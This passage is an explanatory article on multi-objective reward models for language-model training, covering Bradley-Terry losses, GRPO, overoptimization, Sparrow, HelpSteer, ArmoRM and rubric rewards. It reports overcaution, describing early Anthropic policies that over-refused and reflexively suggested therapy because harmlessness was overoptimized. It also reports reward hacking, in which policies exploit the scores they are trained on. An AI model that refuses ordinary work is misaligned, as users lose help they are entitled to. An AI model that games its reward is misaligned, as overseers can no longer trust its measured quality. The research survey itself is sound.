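# Attribute-decomposed and multi-objective reward models for language model training

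## Why reward models were split into attributes

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, higher for better answers. Developers use reward models to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Early reward models for language models gave each answer one overall score. Attribute-decomposed, or multi-objective, reward models score several qualities separately, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a formula combines those scores into the single number that training requires.

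A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which is a different goal from serving the person who asks. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that for many tasks, nobody can write the user's goal down as a formula. There is no formula for how funny a reply is, for example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains a reward model to learn the goal from people's judgements. This assumes that some function assigning a single number to each answer can express what the user wants, and that a neural network can approximate that function. Splitting the score into attributes relaxes the first assumption only partly, because the policy still trains on one number at the end.

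Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method mainly to a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared short clips of a program playing Atari games. Researchers applied it to language models in 2019, and OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT.

### Learning a score from pairs of answers

The usual training data consist of pairs. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model itself is normally an existing language model with one small layer added, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. To learn from the pairs, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the formula reads the gap between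 them as a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's actual choice.

Suppose the person chose A, and the reward model scored A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the formula gives a probability of 0.69 that the person chooses A, and the loss is −log(0.69), or about 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability of the person's choice would be 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. Each training step pushes the score of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, by an amount that grows with the error (0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second). The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged, and a single score has no meaning in isolation.

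This procedure does not record why the person chose A. A may have been more accurate, more polite, or just longer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for practitioners, lists this "scalar collapse" among the limits of Bradley-Terry models, along with their inability to represent ties and their tendency to favour long answers. The remedies it lists include separate scores for helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

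### Training a policy against the score

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to raise its average score. The standard objective subtracts a penalty:

average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from where it started, and β sets how large the penalty for that movement is.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used way to do this, and most of the rubric-based training in recent work builds on it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers from the policy (64 in that paper), scores them, and computes an "advantage" for each: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, four answers with rewards 0, 1, 1 and 2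 get advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely. It also caps the incentive to change the policy by a lot in one step and includes a KL penalty. GRPO uses the group's average as its baseline, whereas the older algorithm PPO needs a second network about as large as the policy to estimate one.

### Overoptimization

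A reward model learns to approximate human judgement from a limited number of comparisons, and a policy trained against it for long enough will find answers that it scores too highly. The reward then keeps rising while the real quality of the answers, which improved at first, levels off and falls. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they call the decline in quality overoptimization.

Measuring the curve with human raters would cost a great deal, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans. They declared one reward model with 6 billion parameters to be the truth, the "gold" model, and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and optimized policies against the proxies while keeping track of the gold score. They tried both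 reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose and then declined. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found these fits:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures the early gain and β (unrelated to the penalty weight above) measures how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and going past it makes the answers worse. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak. The KL penalty did not. In their setup it had the same effect as stopping early, though they warned that this result could depend heavily on training settings.

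They also tested whether the proxy could simply be the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If it were, optimizing the proxy would still raise the gold score, but more slowly, because some of the optimization would go toward the noise. The gold score fell instead, so either the errors have a less simple form or the policy is reaching kinds of answers on which the proxy is systematically wrong.

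More data brings only slow improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the gain by about 40%. For their smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), but growth in line with the number of comparisons, or with its square root, fitted far worse. They selected and reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy, so the exact curve may differ with reinforcement learning. Still, if more comparisons help this slowly, changing what the reward model measures becomes more attractive.

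### Helpful, honest, harmless

Most of this literature starts from three attributes proposed by Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic. Their paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, defined an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful system clearly attempts the task and asks for missing details. An honest one gives accurate information, with confidence that matches how often it is right, and does not misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless one refuses to assist with dangerous acts and avoids offensive or discriminatory language. They chose the three words because they were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what people want, but they acknowledged that the three conflict. For example, no answer to a request for help with a bomb can be both fully helpful and harmless.

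Four months later, in April 2022, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) split the data into helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Crowdworkers either asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful answer, or tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The core dataset held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. There was no separate dataset for honesty. Anthropic told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred answers containing dead web links. When the team later tested its reward model on independent examples, the three cases it got confidently wrong were all failures of honesty, in which it scored a fluent, misleading answer above an admission of ignorance.

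Bai and colleagues still trained one reward model on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data to produce a single score, though they had evidence that this was difficult. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, which makes sense because a flat refusal tends to lose a helpfulness comparison and win a harmlessness one. Larger models handled the mixture better and were less sensitive to its proportions.

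In a newer study of the same data, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness only, harmlessness only, or both. On one set of ordinary chat comparisons (the hard AlpacaEval pairs), the helpfulness-only models picked the better answer 96% of the time and the harmlessness-only models 16%. Of the answers that at least one of these specialist models judged correctly, the mixed models judged only 57% correctly on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This measure is harsh, because when two specialists have opposite biases, at least one of them will be right in nearly every case. On the same chat pairs, the mixed models scored 94%. There is a real tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in small models, but how much of it remains in large ones is less clear, given the trend that Bai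 and colleagues saw.

Their own policies showed that a single score can hide an imbalance between attributes. At an early stage, many of them recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team traced this by scoring helpfulness prompts and harmlessness prompts separately during training. The policy's harmlessness score had reached the extreme top of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness score still had room to grow. A reply like "I can't answer that" scores very well on harmlessness and is easy to learn, so training had overoptimized harmlessness and underoptimized helpfulness. The single reward had no attribute weights to adjust, so the team mixed more helpfulness prompts into training, which partly fixed the problem.

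### Sparrow and the separate rule model

DeepMind went further with its dialogue system Sparrow and split the reward model too. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". They showed each rater one rule and asked the rater to try to get the system to break it. They used the results to train a rule model that estimates the probability that a dialogue violates a given rule. A separate preference model, trained on ordinary choices between answers, served as a proxy for helpfulness.

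The team combined the preference score and the rule scores in two ways. To choose among several finished answers, they multiplied a squashed version of the preference score by the geometric mean of the rule scores. For reinforcement learning, they added the preference score to the plain average of the rule scores, after rescaling both because their ranges differed. If an answer satisfies 22 rules perfectly and scores 0.01 on the last, its geometric mean is 0.82 and its plain average is 0.96, so the penalty for one clear violation was much weaker in reinforcement learning.

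Training on the preference model alone made answers more popular but also increased rule-breaking. Adding the rule model reduced violations, and the final system broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so. Breaking the results down by rule also showed that the system had not improved on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. The team had collected less data on these rules out of concern for the raters' well-being. Others soon adopted the two-model design, including Meta, whose Llama 2 used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

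### Three claims for splitting

The case for splitting comes down to three claims, and none of them follows from the design alone.

One reason for splitting reward models into attributes is that separate scores show a developer which quality an answer lacks. Sparrow's rule-by-rule results illustrate the appeal, but those figures came from human raters rather than a reward model. A reward model's scores are informative in this way only if each one measures the quality it is named for. A "helpfulness" score that mostly tracks length would mislead the developer.

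Separate scores should also let developers adjust how much each attribute counts. With a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results, a children's tutoring service could raise the weight on harmlessness without collecting new comparisons. However, changing the weights does not affect a policy that has already finished training. Glaese and colleagues had a long-term goal of letting users set the trade-off at the time of use, but they had not reached it.

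The remaining claim is that splitting resists reward hacking, because a policy has to fool several scores at once and fooling one will show up as a drop in another. However, GRPO and similar algorithms still receive one number per answer. If the combination rule lets high scores on some criteria make up for failure on others, the policy can collect reward wherever it is easiest to get. Whether splitting moves the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve, or only changes which errors lie beyond it, is an empirical question.

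### Attribute scores, rubrics and new combinations

Split reward models take two main forms. In the first, the model scores every answer on the same few general attributes, whatever the prompt. In the second, the developer checks the answer against a rubric, a list of written criteria that often belongs to one prompt only. If a parent asks about a toddler's fever, an attribute model might return one number for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A rubric might require the answer to give the temperature at which to call a doctor and to warn against aspirin. Another language model, the judge, would then decide whether the answer meets those criteria. Sparrow falls between the two forms because its criteria were written rules that applied to every conversation.

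No training set contains every mixture of qualities, so the usefulness of either form of split reward model depends largely on compositional generalization, which means correctly judging combinations of familiar attributes that were absent from training. A driver who has driven in snow by day and on dry roads by night can mostly combine those skills on a first snowy night, but neither experience included falling snow reflecting the headlights. Similarly, a reward model may have to judge an answer that declines a dangerous request and then usefully explains why and what to do instead. Bai and colleagues wanted this behaviour, which they nicknamed "hostage negotiation", but their data contained almost no examples of it because their workers had always picked the more harmful answer.

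## Training a model to score several attributes

To judge a mixture of qualities, a reward model needs a score for each one, and researchers have obtained those scores in four main ways. They have trained one network to predict people's ratings on several attributes, added a second network that sets the attribute weights for each prompt, trained separate models to find particular kinds of error in parts of an answer, and asked a general-purpose language model to rate each attribute. There is decent evidence that such models pick the better of two answers, but much less that their separate scores measure different qualities.

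### One network with an output for each attribute

When raters only choose between two answers, their reasons go unrecorded. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) tried to capture those reasons by having people rate each answer on five attributes, from 0 to 4. They used a 43-billion-parameter model to generate four answers to each of 10,459 prompts, and a pool of about 200 people in the United States rated them. Helpfulness was the overall judgement. Correctness meant including all the relevant facts without errors, and coherence meant clear and consistent expression. Complexity measured how much expertise someone would need to write the answer, and verbosity measured how much detail it contained. After filtering, 37,120 rated answers remained.

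The reward model is built like a Bradley-Terry one, except that its last layer returns five numbers instead of one. Training minimises the squared error against the human ratings:

loss = average over answers of Σₖ (sₖ − lₖ)²

In this formula, sₖ is the predicted score for attribute k and lₖ is the human rating. Suppose raters gave an answer 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity, and the model predicted 2.5, 3.5, 4, 1.5 and 2. The squared errors add up to 0.75, and training adjusts the network to reduce this total.

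Ratings also show how good each answer was. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) pointed out that Bradley-Terry training may penalise a good answer that narrowly lost in the same way as a terrible one. Ratings put answers to different prompts on one scale too, whereas with Bradley-Terry training an answer that scores 4 on one prompt may be no better than one that scores 2 on another. This difference matters less with GRPO, which compares only answers to the same prompt.

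In the first dataset, one person rated each answer. For the second, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) recruited about 1,000 raters, assigned at least three to each answer, and kept the three ratings that agreed best. Agreement on helpfulness began at a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.79 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and dropped about 10% of the samples because raters still differed widely on them. The final dataset had only 10,681 prompts, with two answers to each.

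The HelpSteer2 paper tests its reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets credit when it scores the better answer higher. Meta's open model Llama 3 70B reached 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2, 73.9% after training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer. Since both HelpSteer datasets use the same five attributes, splitting the score into attributes can't explain the difference between their results. Better answers and more careful ratings are more likely causes.

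NVIDIA also built a much larger version, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by giving a 340-billion-parameter model the same kind of last layer. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), it reached 92.0% on RewardBench, the best result at the time. To get one number per answer from the 70B model, the HelpSteer2 team used this weighted sum:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

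Complexity and verbosity had zero weight. The example answer above would earn a reward of about 6.2. The team chose these weights because they best separated the better from the worse answers in RewardBench, so results on RewardBench slightly overstate how well the weights work.

It isn't clear that the extra outputs improve the final score. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a model trained on the helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench, against 92.4% for a model trained on all five attributes. That gap is too small to show that the other four attributes do harm. Further Bradley-Terry training on response pairs raised the helpfulness-only model's score to 93.7%.

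The HelpSteer2 team used PPO to train a policy against their weighted sum. The policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 0.603 to 0.563, even though correctness had the largest weight in the reward. The team suspected that the training prompts included too few multiple-choice questions, the format of that test.

NVIDIA's SteerLM method uses attribute scores without adding them up. Researchers first use the attribute model to score a large set of existing answers, then train a language model to write an answer from the prompt and the scores together. A user can then request, say, high correctness and low verbosity when using the model. An optional last step samples new answers from this model, scores them and trains the model on them again. In the 2023 HelpSteer work, the attribute model predicted nine labels: HelpSteer's five, plus quality, humour, toxicity and creativity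 from the crowdsourced Open Assistant dataset. The resulting version of Llama 2 70B scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 grades. This was the highest score at the time for an open model that had not trained on the output of more powerful ones.

Nothing in the original method forces an answer to have the requested scores. SteerLM 2.0, which came with HelpSteer2, adds that pressure through Bayes' rule. If a stands for the requested scores, the ideal policy would write answer y to prompt x with a probability that follows this rule:

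P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) × P(y | x)

The first factor on the right is the probability, supplied by the attribute model, that answer y receives the scores a. The second is the probability that an ordinary language model would write y. The team sampled ten answers for each of 20,000 prompts, weighted each answer by this formula, and trained the policy toward the heavily weighted ones. After two rounds, the policy scored 8.28 on MT-Bench (with a newer GPT-4 as grader), against 7.96 for the ordinary fine-tuned model and 8.13 for the PPO policy. It scored below both on AlpacaEval 2.0, so the gain may be specific to prompts with several requirements, which MT-Bench favours.

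### Weights that depend on the prompt

A fixed weighted sum gives correctness the same weight whether the prompt asks for a limerick or tax advice. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that computes the weights from the prompt instead. Its developers pooled several public datasets into 569,000 samples, each rated on only some of 19 attributes, which include helpfulness, coherence and instruction following.

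Training has two stages. In the first, the developers freeze a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and fit the 19 scores as linear functions of its internal state. This is plain linear regression, and an ordinary processor can do it. In the second, they train a small network, the gate, on pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, while the 19 scoring functions stay fixed. The gate reads the network's internal state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 weights that sum to one. The combined score is:

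reward(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ(x) × sₖ(x, y)

Here wₖ(x) is the weight of attribute k for prompt x, and sₖ(x, y) is the score of answer y on that attribute. A final matrix corrects for bias, according to the documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting the internals of reward models. Researchers who use such tools often summarise a reward model as a single direction in the network's internal space along which the reward rises. The library's developers refused to do this for ArmoRM's gate because the direction changes with every prompt.

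On RewardBench, ArmoRM averaged 90.8% over the four main categories, close to the 92.0% of a model more than 40 times its size. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on real user prompts from 49 scenarios, with answers from 14 language models. ArmoRM picked the better answer in 78.7% of the helpfulness pairs but only 66.3% of the harmlessness pairs, though it had scored 92.2% in RewardBench's safety category. Some of its apparent errors will be mistakes in the labels, which came from GPT-4 and matched human annotators on only 78% of a sample of harmlessness pairs. But another reward model, Starling-RM-34B, reached 79.5% on the full set of harmlessness pairs. One likely reason for ArmoRM's drop is that RMB tests whether a model can pick the better of two harmless answers, as well as whether it prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

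The gate's only input is the prompt, so all answers to the same prompt get the same weights. If a harmless-looking question draws a dangerous reply, the gate can't raise the weight on safety. For any one prompt, the overall score is still a weighted sum, so high scores on some attributes can make up for low scores on others.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, criticize ArmoRM, like nearly all reward models, for returning one number where people disagree. They kept ArmoRM's training data but replaced the regression layer with a diffusion model, the kind of network that turns random noise into images. Theirs turns noise into 19 scores. Running it many times on the same answer gives a spread of scores, which tends to have several peaks when human annotators disagree more. With the same underlying language model, it matched or beat ArmoRM across five benchmarks. To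 get a single reward, they averaged over the samples and the attributes, with no gate. Perhaps prompt-dependent weights matter less than good scores, but we can't tell from this experiment because it changed both at once.

### Scoring sentences and spans

All of these models score an answer as a whole. If a long answer contains one false sentence, a single low score doesn't show which sentence to change. People also find it hard to say which of two long answers is better overall when each has different faults. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) therefore proposed Fine-Grained RLHF, in which people mark what is wrong and where.

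The main experiment used questions that need a paragraph-long answer. Annotators marked three kinds of error, and the researchers trained one reward model for each. The first model scores parts of sentences for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. The second scores each sentence for false or unverifiable claims. The third scores the whole answer for missing information, since missing information has no location in the text. During training, the policy receives each score, multiplied by a weight for that kind of error, at the end of the passage it covers.

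If a five-sentence answer has a false claim in its third sentence, a single overall score penalizes all five sentences. The fact model applies the penalty at the end of the third sentence and gives the other four positive scores. Training on these scores requires an algorithm that can use rewards in the middle of an answer, such as PPO, which the 2023 experiments used. Standard GRPO gives each answer one advantage, so a developer would have to add up the local scores first and would lose the information about where in the answer each one applied.

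In experiments on this question-answering task and on reducing toxic language, local rewards gave better results than a single overall score. Human evaluation agreed with the automatic measures on question answering. Changing the weights also changed what the policy learned. A lower weight on the relevance model led to longer answers, because that model penalises padding while the completeness model rewards more content. However, marking spans takes more work than picking the better response, and the error categories have to fit the task. Relevance, factual accuracy and completeness suit reference questions better than short stories.

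### Asking a language model to rate each feature

The fourth design needs no ratings from people. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) wrote a short prompt for each of 13 features, such as whether an answer is factually correct, is easy to understand, or takes the asker's context into account. A general-purpose language model then rated every answer on each feature from 1 to 10. The researchers added answer length as a fourteenth feature and rescaled each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1.

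Human preferences come in only at the end. A logistic regression finds the weight λₖ of each feature that best predicts which answer people chose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σₖ λₖ (sₖ(A) − sₖ(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, but the reward is a weighted sum of 14 scores, so training fits only 14 numbers instead of billions. One of the paper's examples asks what a person can create with Java. The first answer describes Java as a programming language for creating applications, and the second is only the word "Robots". With GPT-3.5 as the rater, the first answer leads by 2.26 on factuality, 0.99 on detail, 0.70 on helpfulness and 2.36 on attention to context, and the two tie on readability. Multiplying each lead by its fitted weight (0.187, 0.235, 0.246 and 0.043, in the same order) and adding the results gives a total lead of 0.93 from these features, which corresponds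 to a probability of 0.72 that a person prefers the first answer. A developer can see directly that almost half of the lead comes from factuality.

The team compared two versions of this model, one with GPT-3.5 as the rater and one with Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. As a baseline, they trained a standard single-score reward model, also based on Flan-T5-XL. The data were 20,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness set and 20,000 from SHP, a collection of questions and replies from online forums.

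The first test measured how much a reward model depends on its training sample. The researchers trained each type twice, on separate halves of the data, used one copy to choose the best of up to 256 answers, and checked whether the other copy agreed. The two copies of the standard model disagreed more as the number of answers grew, while the compositional copies continued to agree closely and needed only about 500 comparisons to become consistent.

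The transfer test used two reference reward models that other developers had trained on much larger and more varied data. The reference model picked the best of n answers, and each small model was judged by how far its scores departed from the reference's. The compositional models' scores were closer to the references'. Because the references' training data included the same two datasets, the test measures how well a model learns from little data, not how well it handles unfamiliar kinds of answers or new combinations of qualities.

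The overoptimization test followed Gao and colleagues, with the reference models as the gold model. The team used each proxy to select the best of n answers, then computed the rank correlation between the average proxy score and the average gold score as n grew. A correlation of 1 means that the gold score rises whenever the proxy score does. Finally, the language model Claude 2 judged whether the answer that each reward model ranked best of 16 beat a randomly chosen one.

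| Reward model | Rank correlation, Anthropic data | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, Anthropic data | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features rated by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Features rated by Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Standard, one score | 0.665 | 0.057 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The top row of the overoptimization results comes from an easier test. Because of the cost, the team ran the GPT-3.5 version with at most 16 answers per prompt, while the others went up to 256. The Flan-T5 version is the fair comparison with the standard model, and its advantage is still large. On SHP, however, the difference between those two models' win rates (0.58 against 0.56) is well within the margin of error.

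Splitting the judgement into features may also contribute less than the language model that does the rating. When Go and colleagues kept only one feature, overall helpfulness, the Flan-T5 version still won 71% of its comparisons on the Anthropic data. It won 75% with six features and 74% with all fourteen, and each of these figures has a margin of error of about three points. The standard model won 59%, so most of the improvement came from asking a capable language model about overall helpfulness, and perhaps a fifth came from adding more features. Go and colleagues explained the gap by suggesting that 20,000 comparisons may be too few to train a standard reward model well, whereas the prompted model can use what it learned from a vast amount of text.

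*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of features, which a developer otherwise makes by hand. A language model compares each text with five others and proposes features that set it apart. A second stage keeps the features that best help another model reconstruct the original texts. Preference models built on these features matched or exceeded those built on the hand-written list. Because the rater is a language model, adding a feature takes only a new sentence of instructions and a refit of the weights. Some later reward models go further and take their principles as text input.

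### Training on pairs and ratings together

Pairs are plentiful and ratings are scarce, which is the main practical weakness of the regression design. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put both kinds of training into one network. The network has two last layers. One returns a single score and trains on pairs, and the other returns attribute scores and trains on ratings:

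loss = Bradley-Terry loss on pairs + squared error on attribute ratings

Both layers take the same internal state as input, so training on either kind of data also changes the input to the other layer. The pairs came from a set of 80,000 comparisons, and the ratings came from the part of HelpSteer2 that overlaps with it.

They tested resistance to reward hacking on prompts from a different source than the training data, with Gemma 2B as both the reward model and the policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the full set of human preferences from that source served as the gold standard. They trained policies with PPO and, separately, used best-of-n selection with up to 405 answers. Some existing defences failed in one setting or the other. With a method that separates length from quality, for example, the gold score rose in best-of-n selection but fell under PPO. Combining the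 scores of two separate models, one trained on pairs and one on attributes, worked better than these defences. In best-of-n selection, however, the combination did worse than the plain pairwise model because the attribute model had too little data. The joint network beat all the baselines in both settings. In a separate comparison of scoring accuracy, a 7B joint model outperformed a 70B baseline trained on the same multi-attribute data.

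One result is awkward for the idea that the attribute scores themselves protect against hacking. The joint network's single score, used alone, did about as well as an average of the single score and the attribute scores. Apparently the ratings helped by improving the shared internal state, and the attribute outputs could then be thrown away. Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this:

average attribute score ≥ c × single score − ε

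In this formula c and ε are constants that depend on the data. The theorem assumes that preferred answers tend to have higher attribute scores on average, so it covers cases where the attributes agree with the overall preference. It gives a lower bound only on the average score across attributes, so an answer can meet the bound with a very low score on one attribute if its others are high. A higher bound also doesn't guarantee a higher score. The theorem mostly doesn't cover answers that trade one quality against another, which are the hard cases for a reward model.

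### Whether the scores are separate measurements

A reward model with five outputs may not provide five separate pieces of information. That depends on the ratings it learned from, and Wang and colleagues published figures for both HelpSteer datasets that help answer the question.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between raters, HelpSteer2 (kappa) |
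|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness are nearly the same rating. Their correlation is 0.94, so one accounts for 89% of the variation in the other. The published means and standard deviations imply that the gap between an answer's two ratings has a standard deviation of only about 0.43 points on the five-point scale. The weighted sum gives helpfulness 0.65 and correctness 0.8, so it puts a total weight of 1.45 on something close to a single quality, compared with 0.45 on coherence. Equal weights would not have given the attributes equal influence either, because coherence ratings vary only half as much as helpfulness ratings.

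The high correlation between helpfulness and correctness has two possible explanations, and the data can't distinguish them. The two qualities may really go together. People who ask questions mostly want correct answers, and the NVIDIA team argued that once nearly all answers are fluent, factual accuracy determines how helpful they are. The correlation may also come from a halo effect, in which a rater who likes an answer rates it higher on everything. The same people rated all five attributes of an answer, which makes a halo effect more likely. Either way, the reward model is trained on few answers that are helpful but wrong, or correct but useless. It can learn to predict both ratings accurately without learning to tell them apart, and it would then have little basis for scoring such answers. This probably also explains why a model trained on helpfulness alone did as well on RewardBench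 as one trained on all five attributes.

Verbosity is the best candidate for a separate measurement because it barely correlates with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and raters agree on it moderately well. The Nemotron report credits the attribute design with separating real helpfulness from artifacts such as length, and that claim is most plausible for verbosity. But verbosity got a weight of zero in the reward. Open Assistant's creativity and humour ratings, which have correlations of 0.34 and −0.10 with overall quality, have the same problem, since an attribute that is independent of overall quality does little to predict which answer people will prefer. Attributes that do predict preferences well tend to repeat the overall rating.

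Go and colleagues found that the language model ratings in their compositional models overlap too, with mostly positive correlations among the features. With GPT-3.5 as the rater, helpfulness had the largest weight (0.246) and readability the fourth largest (0.184). With Flan-T5 as the rater, on the same comparisons, helpfulness fell to ninth place (0.037) and readability had a negative weight (−0.120), which penalises answers for being easy to read. The likely reason is that when several features carry the same information, the regression can split the weight among them in many ways that predict preferences almost equally well. The weights are therefore a poor guide to what people value, and the same caution applies to reading ArmoRM's 19 prompt-dependent weights as an explanation of its judgements.

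Attributes can also interfere with each other inside the network. Tanwar and Atanasova looked for this in their 54 small reward models, which came from six language models, with three random starts for each kind of training data. On average, the mixed models kept 57% of the specialists' correct judgements on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks, but the share varied widely. It was 87% on refusing offensive requests and only about 24% on some tests where the worse answer looks attractive and doesn't follow the instructions.

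To find the cause, they identified the 10% of neurons (individual units in the network's layers) that were most active on helpfulness data in the helpfulness specialists, and did the same for harmlessness. About half of the neurons in the two lists combined appeared in both, compared with 30% for random choices with the same distribution across layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons that appeared in only one list lowered it by about a point at most. The shared group is roughly twice as large as either of the others, so a somewhat larger drop is to be expected, but not one ten times as large.

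A further experiment tested whether the shared neurons serve both objectives or create a conflict between them. The researchers copied these neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model and measured whether the two changes moved its accuracy in the same direction, on a scale from −1 (always opposite) to +1 (always the same). The score on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons, which is fairly good evidence of a conflict. The score on helpfulness tasks was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, a small difference that gives little evidence of one.

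All 54 models had a single output, so the study shows what happens when two attributes have to share one score. A network with a separate output for each attribute can compute different scores from the same neurons, and how much interference would remain in that case is an open question. The models were also small versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and SmolLM2. The largest had 1.7 billion parameters, while reward models used in practice often have 8 billion or more. That largest model lost the least accuracy from mixing. On held-out comparisons of the kind it trained on, its mixed version scored 73.2%, about one point below the average of its two specialists, while the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 lost six points. Among the GPT-2 models, the loss did not shrink steadily with size.

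## Scoring answers against a written rubric

General attributes such as helpfulness and correctness tend to overlap. Rubric criteria are narrower, and each is a concrete statement that is either true of the answer or not.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI, introduces a medical training set. One of its prompts shows how such criteria become a reward. A 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, and the user asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A textbook formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of amount). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq over those four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast can harm the patient.

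### Who writes the criteria

Experts can write the rubrics. Most of this literature uses the example of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it. They wrote about 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. HealthBench began as a test. According to the survey, it showed that the best models had doubled their average score within a year, but that their worst-case performance was still a third lower.

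Physicians' time is expensive, so most training sets use criteria written by a language model. Gunjal and colleagues gave GPT-4o about 20,000 medical questions with their reference answers and asked it to write 7 to 20 criteria for each. They did the same with OpenAI's o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions. The models wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question, close to the minimum.

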